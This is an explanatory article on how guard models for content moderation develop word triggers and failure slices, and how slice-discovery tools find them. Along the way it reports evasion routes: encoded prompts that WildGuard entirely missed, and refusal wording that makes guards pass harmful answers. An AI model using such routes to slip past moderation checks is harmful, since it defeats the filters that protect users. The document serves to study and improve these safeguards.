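# Automatically finding the hidden failure slices of content moderation models

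## Moderation models, failure slices and lexical triggers

Content moderation models are classifiers that sort text into harmful and harmless. Social platforms run them on users' posts, and chatbot developers use them to check both users' messages and the chatbot's answers. Such a classifier is called a guard model, or sometimes a guardrail or safeguard model. It can over-block, flagging harmless text as harmful (a false positive), or miss, passing harmful text as harmless (a false negative).

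A moderation model, or guard, can have a low error rate overall and still have failure slices, which are groups of inputs that share a describable property and on which the guard errs much more often than elsewhere. The cause is often a lexical trigger, a word or short phrase that shifts the guard's verdict even though it does not determine whether the text is harmful. For example, a guard may flag "How do I kill a frozen program?" if "kill" appeared mostly in threats in its training examples. Researchers have measured trigger effects in several current guards, but finding more by reading errors one at a time is slow, so some tools automate the search. Slice discovery groups a model's errors by similarity, and pattern mining looks for words that are unusually common among them. Feature attribution scores how much each word of an input contributed to the verdict, and influence functions estimate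 how individual training examples changed it.

### What goes in, what comes out

Later guards have kept much of the layout of Meta's Llama Guard. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small general-purpose language model on inputs with four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI system's, the conversation itself, and the format for the answer. The model first writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the content is unsafe, adds a line with the codes of the violated categories.

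Because the categories are part of the input, the correct label depends on them. During training the team sometimes deleted every category that a text violated and changed the text's label to "safe". "Harmful" therefore always means harmful under some policy, and two guards can label the same text differently without either malfunctioning.

Other guards differ in the labels they produce. Google's ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No" for each type of harm, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text that some applications would allow and others would not. Guards also now handle more kinds of input. The comparisons in *UniGuard* (2026) include a guard for the step-by-step records of AI agents that use tools, and Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents a small, multimodal guard with open weights.

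### Learning from labelled text

Developers train a guard on texts that people or other models have marked as harmful or harmless, and the number of texts varies widely. Inan and colleagues had 13,997 prompts and responses, labelled by Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe systems for weaknesses), and used three quarters of them for training. In *ShieldGemma*, Google's ShieldGemma Team (2024) reports training on 10,500 mostly machine-written examples, each labelled by majority vote of three human raters. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) reports assembling 1.19 million samples and having several Qwen models vote on the labels of unmarked text.

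A traditional classifier never sees the policy behind the labels. It has to infer the policy from what the harmful examples have in common and how they differ from the harmless ones, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains. A word that occurs mostly in harmful examples therefore helps the model predict the label, whether or not the policy mentions it. gpt-oss-safeguard instead works from a written policy that the developer supplies with each request. However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still perform better.

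The Qwen Team's recipe shows how a link between word and label can get into the data, and how hard it is to keep out. To cover each category of harm, the team had a language model write prompts around chosen keywords, such as "bomb" for explosives. To stop the guard from relying on irrelevant wording, they also generated pairs of similar prompts with opposite labels. Their example pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", which discourages the guard from treating "make" as a sign of harm but leaves "bomb" only on the unsafe side. Correcting that would take a pair with a harmless use of "bomb", such as a question about bath bombs.

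The mix of labels matters as well. The Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples, starting from an even split, made the guard more permissive, so that it passed borderline texts it had previously flagged. (The same report later describes its strict model as the one with extra safe samples, which looks like a slip.)

### From score to verdict

A language model gives every possible next word a score. Let u be the score for "unsafe" and s the score for "safe" at the point where the verdict comes. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, convert the two into a probability of harm,

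p = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ),

and flag the text whenever p is at least a threshold τ. ShieldGemma's formula is the same ratio for "Yes" and "No" with two tuning constants added. A lower τ catches more borderline harm and over-blocks more; a higher τ does the reverse. Wang and Li suggest 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as settings.

Only the gap u − s affects p, which helps explain why a trigger works on some texts and not on others. Suppose "kill" adds 1.5 to the gap. If a prompt has a gap of −1 without the word, adding it raises p from 0.27 to 0.62, and the guard flags the prompt at τ = 0.5. A blander prompt with a gap of −4 goes from 0.02 to 0.08 and passes. So the number of verdicts a trigger flips depends partly on the operator's choice of τ, and the results of a trigger test at one threshold may not hold at another.

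Qwen3Guard outputs its label as text, and the operator chooses between a strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. Wang and Li argue that this design rules out a continuous threshold. That seems too strong, because the weights are public and anyone who runs the model can read the probability of the label word wherever it appears in the output. How well a threshold on that probability would work is a separate question.

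### Counting the two errors

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a guard flags (over-blocking), and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it passes (misses). *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used both to compare 18 guards on prompts, on AI systems' written reasoning and on their final answers. On prompts, the larger PolyGuard model had nearly equal rates, with 9.11% over-blocking and 9.58% misses. Most guards lean toward one kind of error. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 mainly over-block, while WildGuard, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard mainly miss harmful texts.

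Published comparisons often give only the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the guard catches). F1 doesn't show which kind of error a guard tends to make. In Wu and colleagues' prompt test, Llama Guard 2, which over-blocks, scored 70, and the larger Llama Guard 3, which misses harmful prompts, scored 73.

A benchmark score also reflects disagreements about policy. The largest Qwen3Guard scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts. On Aegis, another test set, the same model scores higher in strict mode (91.4) than in loose mode (76.0), evidently because the two sets use different definitions of harmful content.

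A source's false-positive rate may not use the usual denominator, so it is worth checking. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten moderation systems on 68 harmful conversations from publicly reported incidents and on 68 corrected versions. LLM Guard flagged 52 of the harmful conversations and 35 of the corrected ones. The paper reports LLM Guard's false-positive rate as 40.23%, which is 35 divided by all 87 flags. By the usual definition the rate is 35 out of 68, or 51%. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the corrected conversations but only 8 of the harmful ones. These figures are rough, with only 68 conversations of each kind, but they show that a system can make no errors of one kind and many of the other.

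### Failure slices, with an example

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, gave the standard formal definition of a slice on which a model underperforms. In terms of loss, a number that is larger the worse the model's output, the condition is

E[loss | inside the slice] > E[loss | outside the slice] + ε,

where E stands for the expected value and ε is a margin that the investigator chooses. If the loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is just the error rate. In part of their own work Eyuboglu and colleagues set the margin at 10 percentage points of accuracy.

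In a hypothetical test of 10,000 harmless prompts, 300 use "kill" innocently. The guard flags 120 of those 300 and 194 of the other 9,700, for an overall false-positive rate of 3.14%, which many operators would accept. But the rate is 40% inside the slice and 2% outside it, a 38-point gap that exceeds any sensible margin. The slice contains 3% of the prompts and produces 38% of the false alarms. Yet reducing its rate to 2% would lower the overall rate only from 3.14% to 2%, a change that someone watching only the average could easily mistake for noise.

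*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compares the slice with the whole population instead of with the remainder. If the slice makes up a share π of the data, this gap is (1 − π) times the gap with the remainder. Here the choice makes little difference, since the gap is 0.97 × 38, or 36.9 points, instead of 38. For a slice that covers half the data, it would halve the gap.

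Larger slices also give more precise estimates of the flag rate. If 120 of 300 prompts are flagged, the true rate probably lies between about 34% and 46%. Four flags in ten prompts is also 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 12% to 74%.

Besides having a high error rate, a slice must be coherent, meaning that its members share a property a person can name. Without this requirement, one could collect the 314 wrongly flagged prompts, call them a slice, and report an error rate of 100%. "Harmless prompts containing 'kill'" meets the requirement, but "prompts the guard got wrong" does not, because nobody could use that description to predict the next error.

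Eyuboglu and colleagues distinguish three causes of failure slices. The training data may contain too few examples like those in the slice, the model may have learned a correlation that does not hold there, or the training labels for such examples may be unusually noisy. Any of these could explain the "kill" slice, and its error rate is not enough to tell which one does.

### Association, reliance and slice

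Three findings about a word are easy to confuse. A label association is a statistical link between the word and a label in the training data. Model reliance means that the word changes the trained model's classification. A failure slice, as above, is a concentration of errors. A word can be associated with a label without the model relying on it, and the model can rely on a word without producing a failure slice.

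Suppose nine in ten training texts containing "kill" are harmful, compared with half of all training texts. This is a label association. Now suppose the developers also included many harmless sentences containing the word, and replacing "kill" with "stop" in new prompts changes none of the model's verdicts. The association is still in the data, but the model does not rely on it. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) likewise points out that counting words and labels without examining the model cannot show whether the model uses the associations found.

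If a second guard is trained on the same data without enough of those harmless sentences, and replacing "kill" changes many of its verdicts, then it relies on the word. On a channel for reporting threats, where nearly every text with "kill" really is a threat, this guard may err no more on those texts than on others, so there is no slice. The same model would have the 40% slice on a help desk for programmers.

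Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured this kind of reliance in a classifier of film reviews. They took 100 reviews that contained a numerical rating and edited only the number. Deleting it flipped 9% of the predictions, and replacing it with ten minus the original rating flipped 34%, so the classifier clearly relied on the number. This should do little harm on ordinary reviews, since the number usually agrees with the text.

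A failure slice can also exist without any association between words and labels. In Wu and colleagues' test, WildGuard had an F1 score of 86 on all prompts but zero on prompts that an attacker had disguised by encoding, so it caught none of the harmful ones. Encoded text contains hardly any recognisable words that could be associated with a label, so a list of suspicious words would not have revealed this slice.

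Calling a word a trigger requires evidence that the guard relies on it. The most direct evidence comes from a counterfactual edit, a minimal rewrite that removes or adds the suspected word without changing the correct label. The 40% rate in the "kill" example is a good reason to make such edits, but it does not establish reliance by itself, because the guard might be responding to something else the 300 prompts share, such as descriptions of video games.

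### What each tool needs

The tools an investigator can use depend on their level of access. At the lowest level, they can send text to the guard and receive a verdict, sometimes with a score. The next level adds access to the model's weights, and the one after that adds the training data. Labelled errors are a separate requirement, since someone must have decided what the right verdict was.

| Tool | Needs |
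|---|---|
| Slice discovery | Labelled errors on held-out text; queries are enough to collect the verdicts |
| Pattern mining for error-prone words | The same |
| Counting label associations | Training data; no model |
| Counterfactual edits | Queries, and a check that the label still holds |
| Feature attribution by gradients | Weights |
| Feature attribution by altering the input | Queries, preferably with scores |
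| Influence functions | Weights and training data |

The text for slice discovery has to be held out from training because, as Yu and colleagues note, deep models fit their training data almost perfectly, and the few errors left there are a poor guide to errors on new inputs. Fresh labelled text can be hard to get. *CorrectGuard* (2026) studies guards whose live traffic is unlabelled, so it runs 13 public datasets through each guard and records where the verdict disagrees with the dataset's label. An investigator can do the same for slice discovery, but may find slices that hardly occur in the guard's real traffic and miss some that occur there.

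Outside researchers often can't access a moderation model's weights. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guard models, several of which, including those from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, were available only through a commercial API. Researchers outside these companies therefore can't compute gradients or influence functions for those models.

Training data are even scarcer. Of the 18 guards that Wu and colleagues list, 13 were trained wholly or partly on in-house data. Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard 4 were trained only on in-house data, while ShieldGemma and the earlier Llama Guards combined it with a public dataset. WildGuard, PolyGuard and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard are among the few whose training data all come from named datasets. An outsider can therefore download the weights of most widely used guards and score the words of an input, but cannot trace a verdict back to all the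 training examples behind it.

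## Word triggers documented in current guard models

Much of what researchers know about word triggers concerns WildGuard, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, because its training data, WildGuardMix, are public. Anyone can count which words go with which label in those data and then check whether the guard reacts to them. Investigators can use the findings to test discovery tools, since a tool that works should recover at least these words when run on WildGuard.

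### Ordinary words linked to harm

In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) ranked the words in the training data of WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard by local mutual information, a statistic that favours words that are both common and unevenly split between the harmful and harmless labels. WildGuard's harmless training prompts tend to be questions and its harmful ones commands, so the top words linked to harm include "write", "generate" and "create", and even small words such as "of" and "that". Text-mining software often drops such common words, and a discovery tool that did so here would miss some of the words linked to harm.

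These are associations between words and labels, so the team still had to show that the guards rely on them. They took the 100 words most strongly linked to the harmful label, combined between 1 and 100 of them at random into strings, and submitted each string to the guard as a prompt. One string began "controversial target from against". The strings contain no request, so the team counted every flag as over-blocking. Both guards generally flagged more strings as the number of harm-linked words grew, which did not happen with words drawn at random from the vocabulary.

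Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) object in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that piling up words of one kind may change a text's meaning or add real evidence of harm. The objection has some merit for the longest strings, because a human moderator who saw eighty words typical of requests for harassment and fraud might hesitate too. Random words don't control for that. The test is good evidence that these words jointly shift the verdict, but it doesn't measure how much a single one of them shifts it in a normal sentence. Measuring that would require counterfactual edits.

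Words linked to the harmless label push the other way: they made both guards miss more harmful prompts, NemoGuard far more than WildGuard.

### Where WildGuard over-blocks

Tasawong and colleagues ran six guards on six public benchmarks. WildGuard caught the most harmful content, with an average recall of 93.6%, but its average precision was 69.2%, so roughly three in ten of its flags were wrong. Llama Guard 3 had the highest average precision, 82.9%, and an average recall of 74.1%. The other four (ShieldGemma, NemoGuard and two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis guard) had average precision between 61% and 75%.

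The team measured what share of each prompt's words came from its two lists to see whether words explain WildGuard's false alarms. The table gives the average shares for harmless prompts only.

| Data | Words linked to "harmless" | Words linked to "harmful" | WildGuard's precision | WildGuard's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | | |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
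| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% | 85.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% | 99.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% | 91.2% |
| OR-Bench (hard subset) | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 99.2% |

Only XSTest has a mix of harmless prompts similar to the one in the training data, and WildGuard is most precise on XSTest. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains, so false-positive rates are a fairer comparison. These are easy to calculate for two of the benchmarks. WildGuard flagged about 3 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest (1.2%) and about 45 of the 100 in JailbreakBench (45%).

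NemoGuard's results make it less likely that JailbreakBench's difficulty alone explains the pattern. NemoGuard has different word lists, and by those lists XSTest is the unfamiliar benchmark. Its harmless prompts contain 29.9% harm-linked words and 15.8% safe-linked ones, while those in the other five benchmarks contain more safe-linked words than harm-linked ones. NemoGuard flagged about 38 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, over ten times as many as WildGuard, but only 26 of the 100 in JailbreakBench. It was also more precise than WildGuard on OR-Bench, ToxicChat and the OpenAI set. The two guards' relative performance therefore changes roughly as expected from their word lists.

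WildGuard's word list is far from a perfect predictor of its errors. The harmless prompts in WildGuardTest lean towards harm-linked words, yet WildGuard's precision there is 92.6%, perhaps because the set comes from the same source as its training data. On OR-Bench, five of the six guards had precision below 57%, so the word list can't be the only reason for WildGuard's poor result there.

The best evidence that WildGuard does more than count words comes from XSTest's harmful prompts. By its word lists they look harmless, with 36.2% safe-linked words and 13.5% harm-linked ones, the reverse of the harmful prompts in its training data. It caught 91.5% of them anyway. (The paper's appendix describes these prompts as commands, which is hard to square with its own word counts.)

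### What happens when the words count for less

Tasawong and colleagues also tried to subtract the effect of the words from WildGuard's score at test time. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and scored the shuffled version as well. The corrected score is

f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X),

where f is the guard's raw score, λ is a weight based on the share of listed words in the prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction.

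Correcting for harm-linked words at full strength (α = 1) raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%, so the guard missed 13.7% of harmful prompts instead of 6.4%. A milder correction (α = 0.6) gave 72.7% precision and 90.9% recall, and raised the F1 score from 79.6 to 80.8, the largest gain at any setting. Correcting for safe-linked words instead raised recall slightly, to 95.0% at most, and lowered precision to 65.1%.

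So the words are useful evidence on average, and a guard that ignores them corrects some verdicts but gets others wrong that it used to get right. Raising the threshold has a similar drawback, and it would be the natural baseline for judging the correction. It might not help much with WildGuard, which the team found to be extremely confident whether right or wrong. They conclude that the problem should be fixed in training.

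### Refusal wording in guards that check answers

Tasawong and colleagues tested only how guards classify prompts. Guards that judge a chatbot's answers have a different trigger, refusals, which Feng and colleagues traced to the training data. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "harmless". In GR-Train, the training data for a guard called GuardReasoner, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

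The imbalance arises because developers often collect harmless answers from chatbots with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and harmful answers from models without it. Each label may be correct, but the data contain almost no examples from which a guard could learn that an answer with refusal wording can still be harmful.

Feng and colleagues tested nine guards from six families and found that refusal wording made most of them miss harmful answers. WildGuard was the worst affected. On its own test set, refusal wording could reverse a correct verdict for 37.7% of the harmful answers, compared with 0.7% for neutral wording. These rates are closer to the worst case than to what ordinary traffic would produce. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data are not public, also showed the effect. GuardReasoner showed it too, at 16% to 22% depending on its size, even though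 it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

Two NVIDIA guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data were much less sensitive, at about 5%, barely above their rates for neutral wording. That dataset includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers that go beyond plain refusals, for example by explaining a danger or offering an alternative. This supports the idea that the training data create the trigger, but it isn't a controlled experiment because the guards also differ in other ways, such as size. Size seems to matter, since in the three families with two sizes, the smaller model was more affected, by an average of 6 to 7 points.

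The guard models responded more to the meaning of a refusal than to any single word. A discovery tool that examines words one at a time would therefore underestimate this trigger, and one that looks only at user prompts would miss it.

Feng and colleagues also repaired seven of the guards without retraining them. With the weights frozen, they learned an on/off switch for each attention head and neuron, the small components that make up the network's layers. They trained the switches so that the components left on would reproduce the guard's normal verdicts and the ones turned off would reproduce its mistaken verdicts. They then permanently disabled the components that were turned off, which were 0.7% to 8.6% of the total, depending on the guard.

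On WildGuardTest, the repair cut the average rate of misses due to refusal wording from 16.4% to 3.4%. The average F1 score for harmful answers fell by only 0.3 points, and the guards could still recognise genuine refusals. The repair also worked on other test sets, including one where the rate fell from 20.4% to 4.1%. It worked least well on the smaller GuardReasoner, whose rate was still 11.7%. To learn the switches, the team needed access to the weights and 300 examples of the trigger's effect, so someone has to find the trigger first.

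### Detectors of prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attempt to override an AI system's instructions with text in a user's message or in a document the system reads. Some developers train detectors for it, and others fine-tune the chatbot to resist it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* that a single word common in attacks, such as "override", raises false refusals by up to 50%.

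Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, flagged 9.1% of nearly 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of 113 harmless prompts containing attack-like words, a gap of 49.4 percentage points. But each of the 113 prompts contains three such words. These prompts also come from a different source, a test set called NotInject that accompanied the InjecGuard detector, so they may differ from the ordinary ones in more than their trigger words.

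The same team ran a better test, which was to delete the trigger words from the 113 prompts and submit them again.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | With trigger words | Trigger words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

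On this evidence, the trigger words add between 1 and 30 points. Lakera Guard has a failure slice here, but most of it remains without the trigger words, so something else about these prompts must be causing that part. The deepset detector flags most harmless text whether or not it contains trigger words. Nearly all of Prompt Guard 2's flags depend on the trigger words (about 13 prompts with them and 2 without), although it appears to perform best of the five models.

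General guards react to the same words. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) found that WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian wrongly blocked NotInject prompts more often as the number of trigger words in them increased.

A surface cue can be a question's position in the prompt as well as a word. When Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt, a Mistral model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection failed to give a usable answer to 1% of the first questions and 90% of the second.

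### Probes that read a model's internal state

A separate guard model adds cost and delay, so some developers instead use a probe, a small classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations as it processes the text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that frequently flag harmless prompts containing sensitive biological terms, even though the activations could reflect what the user means and not just the words. These false positives are a problem for anyone who works in biology.

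*The Illusion of Intent*, also from 2026, reports a more drastic result for linear probes, the simplest kind. Removing the most predictive words lowered their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one.

That is strong evidence of reliance on words, but a probe with no useful information should score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means the probe ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones at least nine times in ten, so the edited prompts must still have differed in some systematic way that the probe associated with the wrong label. The result therefore doesn't show that the activations contain no information about intent.

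*Segment-Level Coherence* also reports evidence against word matching. Its probes still worked on models fine-tuned to use enciphered text, with an AUROC of up to 98.85%, so they can't have been matching the visible spelling of words. They may still have been matching words if the model deciphers the text internally before the probe reads it.

### Why a good XSTest score can mislead

Some recent guards seem to have overcome the problem. The evidence usually comes from XSTest, a hand-written set of 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful ones for contrast. A typical harmless prompt asks how not to "bomb" a school test. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a guard that writes the best case for a harmless reading of the prompt and the best case for a harmful one, then compares them. It flags 4.8% of the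 harmless prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), by the same three researchers, introduces LR-GUARD, which makes the comparison without writing it out and flags 4.0%, or two fewer prompts.

These good results show that the two guards can use context to interpret "bomb" or "kill", at least in sentences like these. But a guard can evidently flag few XSTest prompts and still have word triggers. WildGuard flagged only about 1.2% of the same prompts in Tasawong and colleagues' test, and its triggers are well documented.

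This may be because XSTest resembles WildGuardMix. The alarming word in each harmless prompt is surrounded by words that the training data link to harmlessness, and these may outweigh it. The low-scoring versions of ARBITER and LR-GUARD were also trained on WildGuardMix, so the same explanation could apply to them.

Both guards do much worse on the Aegis 2.0 test set, where the same versions of ARBITER and LR-GUARD flag 38% and 40% of harmless prompts, respectively. Triggers may not be the cause, since Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix may define harm differently. Versions trained on Aegis 2.0 flag 13% and 16%. Still, the rates are too high to support the ARBITER paper's claim that the guard shows no tendency to over-refuse.

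PHTest is another set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito, but a program generated the prompts. Lek and colleagues ran the same guards on PHTest and XSTest. The F1 scores below cover both the harmful and harmless prompts in XSTest.

| Guard | F1 on XSTest | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 94.6 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 90.8 | 19.8% |
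| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.4 | 5.2% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 86.7 | 19.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 83.4 | 6.8% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 79.9 | 72.1% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 41.2 | 2.0% |

WildGuard has the best XSTest score but flags over four times as many harmless PHTest prompts as Llama Guard 3. PHTest contains no harmful prompts, so a guard can do well on it by flagging hardly anything. ShieldGemma's low F1 on XSTest suggests that it did well on PHTest this way.

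Lek and colleagues also showed guards each XSTest prompt from left to right, a tenth at a time, and recorded the guard's estimate of harm at every step. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard often jumped from low confidence to near certainty that a prompt was harmful when a suspicious fragment appeared, such as "credit card details". A jump is a sign of a trigger when the rest of the prompt makes the request harmless but the estimate stays high. The jump alone is not an error, since a careful human reader would also become alarmed on reaching the decisive words of a harmful request.

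## Grouping a model's errors by similarity

Slice discovery starts with labelled texts that the guard has already classified. Unlike the studies that exposed WildGuard's triggers, it requires neither training data nor a list of suspect words. It usually has three steps. First, a language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm then looks for groups of texts with similar embeddings on which the guard makes many errors. Finally, a person or a language model reads the texts in each group and describes what they have in common.

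Each embedding can be pictured as a point. The question "How do I kill a frozen program?" would lie near other questions about crashing software and farther from a question about killing weeds.

### Searching for one bad region

d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, use the classifier's own last hidden layer as the embedding, so their method needs access to the model's internals. They place a ball somewhere in the space and give each text a weight,

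kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0),

where xᵢ is the text's embedding, μ is the centre of the ball, and a larger τ makes the ball smaller. A text at the centre has a weight of 1, and the weight falls to 0 at the edge. The algorithm then moves and resizes the ball to maximise the weighted average loss,

Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S.

The minimum size S stops the ball from shrinking onto the single worst error. To find a second region, the algorithm reduces the losses of the texts it has already covered and searches again.

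Nobody has an automatic way to choose the region size S. d'Eon and colleagues found that regions with 0.1% of the data were hard to describe and that regions with 10% included too many correct predictions. They settled on 5% for text, which is too large for many guards. In the earlier hypothetical test with 10,000 harmless prompts, a 5% region would hold 500 prompts, but the guard made only 314 false alarms. Even if the region included all 314, 37% of its verdicts would be correct.

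The team tested Spotlight on a small sentiment classifier, using 20,000 Amazon reviews. They struggled to see patterns by reading the reviews in each region, so they listed the words that were unusually frequent there. The first region contained Spanish reviews, which the English-only classifier consistently labeled negative. The second contained long-winded reviews of novels. In the third, customers mentioned returns and customer service, and the classifier labeled their reviews negative with high confidence even when they weren't.

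The errors in that third region look a lot like the result of a lexical trigger, since "problem" and "returned" are among its most typical words. But the classifier might be reacting to any description of faulty goods. We can't tell which from the region alone, but we could find out with counterfactual edits.

d'Eon and colleagues also warn that Spotlight may behave differently on models that rely on a spurious cue, which is exactly the case of interest here. Their example is a bird classifier that looks at the background instead of the bird. Its last layer would mostly represent backgrounds, so land birds and water birds photographed over water would end up in the same place. In the same way, a guard that reacts to "kill" might put threats and harmless uses of the word close together. A region around them would mix false alarms with correct flags, and its average loss might look unremarkable.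 Searching among the harmless texts alone would avoid this.

### Sorting all the texts at once

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, divides the whole dataset into groups instead of hunting for one region at a time. An obvious way to do this is to add each text's loss to its embedding as one more number and then run a standard clustering algorithm. The team found that this often fails, probably because the other numbers drown out the loss. Domino therefore treats the embedding, the true label and the prediction as three separate things. Each group has a typical position and spread in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. The algorithm adjusts the groups to maximise

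Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ,

where Sⱼ is group j and zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, true label and prediction for text i.

A high weight γ tends to produce groups that contain one kind of error but may have no common theme, while a low γ produces groups that have a theme but may contain few errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10 and advise users to lower it if the groups seem incoherent.

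Suppose two groups both contain mostly harmless prompts, and the guard flags 90% of the first and 10% of the second. For a prompt that the guard flagged, the prediction term favours the first group by 9 to 1. Raising that ratio to the tenth power gives about 3.5 billion to 1. However, Domino typically works with 128 numbers per embedding, so an average difference of 0.17 per number in the logarithm of P(z | S) is enough to cancel it. The meaning of the text therefore still strongly influences which group an error joins.

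Domino fits 25 groups and returns those in which the predictions differ most from the true labels. It starts by spreading the groups evenly over the four possible outcomes (correct flags, correct passes, false alarms and misses), so only about six begin as groups of false alarms. If a guard model had dozens of triggers for false alarms, each of those six groups would have to cover several of them.

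A 2022 study tested such methods on 1,235 purpose-built cases, each with a trained model and a known failure slice. Domino recovered the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The cases used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, but no text.

In 706 of the benchmark's cases, the model had learned to rely on something that merely correlated with the label, as a guard does with a trigger word, so these cases are more relevant to trigger words than the headline figure. In those that used photographs, Domino did worse than a baseline that simply sorts the data into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. This is probably because a model with one strong false cue errs mainly where the cue and the label disagree, so its false alarms already form the slice. An investigator should therefore read the list of false alarms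 before clustering. With many triggers, the list will mix their slices together, and the baseline can't separate them.

For photographs, the share of a discovered slice's top ten members that belonged to the true slice was nearly 15 points higher with embeddings from a separate, general-purpose model than with the classifier's own activations. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a false cue, since such a model is likely to represent the cue internally. If the guard's weights are available, its own activations on the harmless texts would be worth trying.

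### Results on text

According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), research on slice discovery has mostly concerned image classification, with a few narrow language tasks such as sentiment analysis. The main benchmark for text classifiers is DEIM, from *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023). It comes with Edisa, a method that resembles Domino but replaces the true label with the distance between that label and the classifier's predicted probabilities, so it can distinguish a borderline mistake from a confident one.

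Three of DEIM's nine datasets contain online comments from the Jigsaw collection that mention gender, race or religion, labelled as toxic or not. Each tool learned error patterns from labelled comments, then picked new comments that the classifier was likely to get wrong. The table shows the share of these comments that the classifier did get wrong. The share for the random sample approximates the classifier's ordinary error rate.

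| Classifier and topic | Random sample | Least confident predictions | Domino | Edisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 43.5% | 50.2% | 70.1% | 65.4% |
| BERT, race | 39.6% | 48.6% | 66.7% | 73.6% |
| BERT, religion | 17.4% | 48.6% | 53.3% | 87.4% |
| ELECTRA, gender | 12.4% | 43.8% | 31.1% | 32.6% |
| ELECTRA, race | 16.0% | 44.7% | 35.5% | 43.8% |
| ELECTRA, religion | 24.4% | 54.2% | 46.3% | 78.9% |

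The tools performed well on BERT, but on two of the topics BERT was wrong about four times in ten, which is not far from guessing. ELECTRA is closer to a classifier that someone might deploy. On ELECTRA, picking the comments it was least confident about worked better than Domino on every topic and better than Edisa on two of the three. Hua and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA made too few errors for Edisa to learn from.

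DEIM also tests whether a tool can group errors that share a known feature, such as a mention of women. According to the paper, half of each test set consists of such errors and the other half of randomly chosen texts. A tool that put everything into an error slice would therefore have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. On the gender comments, Edisa had a precision of 52% and a recall of 95%, and Domino had 52% and 99%, so neither did much better than such a tool. On race and religion, both had a precision below 30%.

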